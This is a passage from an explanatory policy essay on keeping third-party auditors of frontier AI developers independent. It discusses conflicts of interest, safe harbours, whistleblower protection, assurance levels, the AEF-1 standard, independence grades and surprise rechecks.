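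Income from clients is another kind of stake. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven equally large clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire the same firm. The auditor could take on other work, but it would then need staff with expertise beyond frontier AI.

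A register of interests can only reveal a conflict of interest. Someone still has to decide whether the conflict is serious, and if every qualified person has one, disclosure doesn't provide a better auditor. Undeclared stakes are also hard to find, though a false declaration gives a regulator something specific to punish.

A record of contacts could include disputes over an auditor's draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct mistakes, and want auditors to document each response and, where appropriate, include it in the final record. If a developer got an auditor to change "three of eight models" to "a limited number of models", a regulator could then see who asked for the change and why. Brundage and colleagues also propose that the auditor confirm that the developer's public summary is fair, which would make it harder to hide a bad finding there.

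### Protecting researchers and employees

Companies can also sue their critics. A developer whose share price fell after an honest report might blame the auditor for the loss. Audit firms are usually much smaller than the developers they examine, so Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest systems, where outside checks matter most.

One proposal is a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects auditors and researchers who act in good faith, follow published rules for testing, report problems responsibly and don't misuse confidential information. It would protect them from lawsuits and from account suspensions, which Facebook used against the New York University researchers. Developers could promise much of this in contracts and on their websites without waiting for a law.

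Too much protection might leave people harmed by a model with nobody to sue, if the auditor couldn't be held liable for careless work and the developer could defend itself by pointing to the clean audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore oppose blanket immunity. A safe harbour also doesn't oblige a developer to let a researcher see an unreleased model.

Employees who help evaluators need protection from their employer, as the dismissals at OpenAI suggest. For audits at the highest levels of confidence, Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and payments for revealing hidden information. A payment could make up for a lost salary, but it might also attract weak or false claims, so someone would have to check them. Legal bans don't guarantee protection either. Congress banned interference with Boeing's certifying engineers in 2020, and the regulator alleged a new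 case within about three years.

### How independent is independent enough?

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a Stanford workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation organisation, criticised how companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Two proposals try to rank the many steps between this self-assessment and full independence.

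Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The independence rules get stricter at each higher level.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can rule out | Independence rules | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Glaring problems, if the company is truthful | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
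| AAL-2 | Months | Carelessness in the areas examined | Waiting periods, varied income, disclosed contract terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment | Money must come from someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company | Several independently selected teams | Several million dollars a year |

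In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They recommended it for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. Under this plan, a developer could keep paying its auditors until AAL-3, which they thought might be possible in early 2027 at best. Yet auditors at the lowest level, who mostly have to rely on what the company tells them, are arguably the easiest to mislead or pressure. Independent payment was part of the package that improved the Gujarat auditors' work, even though those auditors made only short, routine visits. AI auditors may therefore not need to wait for AAL-3 to be paid independently.

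AEF-1 is a more modest standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025 with members including METR and SecureBio, recommends it as a basis for contracts with developers. Brundage and colleagues call it the first standard for frontier AI evaluation. They say it forbids payment that depends on the result, lets evaluators choose their methods, and requires disclosure of conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also covers disclosure of who the evaluator is, what it examined, and any limits on access or publication.

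The standard is voluntary, and SecureBio still got far less time with OpenAI's Astra model than the standard recommends. But readers could compare that time with the recommendation. A regulator or a large customer could refuse to rely on evaluations that don't meet the standard.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence. The grade for control is 0 for self-review, 2 if a separate organisation does the audit but the company pays, and 3 if someone else appoints and pays the auditor and the auditor has enforceable access. The grade for evidence depends on who could have falsified it. It is only 1 for logs that the developer can alter, even if the AI agent can't.

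The third grade concerns shared technology. Many auditors now use AI, and an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks may have the same blind spots. If each overlooks a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the chance that both overlook it is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 20%, this chance is 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, 12% if ρ is 0.5, and 20% if their mistakes are identical, because the auditor then catches no fault that the system missed.

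An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit therefore gets a 1 if it relies on logs that the developer could have changed, even if the auditor has independent funding. This rule stops a developer from advertising its auditor's independence while controlling everything the auditor sees. It can also make different audits look alike, so readers need all three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a high grade doesn't make a system safe, and that a badly designed audit can produce only "well-attested irrelevance".

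### Which of these measures need names?

Secrecy makes an evaluator harder to reach. Most alternatives don't prevent the company from reaching the evaluator, but they make a bribe or threat less useful or riskier. The alternatives differ in who needs to know the evaluator's identity.

| Measure | Pressure it reduces | Who needs to know the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Whoever runs the draw; in an audit, also the company |
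| Pay from a pool | Threats to withhold fees | The pool's managers |
| Surprise rechecks | Bribery, and careless work | Whoever compares the results |
| Ban on coercion | Threats, corrupt offers and lies | The authority that enforces it |
| Fixed term | Dismissal after a bad report | The company and the regulator |
| Waiting period | Job offers | A regulator, ideally the public too |
| Register of conflicts | Influence through shares and personal ties | A regulator, ideally the public too |
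| Safe harbour | Lawsuits and account suspensions | A court, if there is a dispute |

A licensing agency that picks its own reviewers can combine secrecy with most of these measures. It can draw names by lot, pay the reviewers itself and record their shareholdings in a confidential register. But the public then has to trust the agency to notice conflicts of interest, whereas outsiders could use China's published list of committee members to look for them.

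For AI auditors, whom the developer will know under any of these arrangements, secrecy can add protection only from outsiders.

Rechecks also need some secrecy. In Gujarat, every auditor under the new system knew that the engineers would repeat a fifth of the readings, but not which fifth. The list that leaked to KPMG was valuable because it revealed which audits would be checked. A regulator that rechecks AI audits could publish the names of all the auditors and keep secret only which audits it will repeat until the second team arrives.
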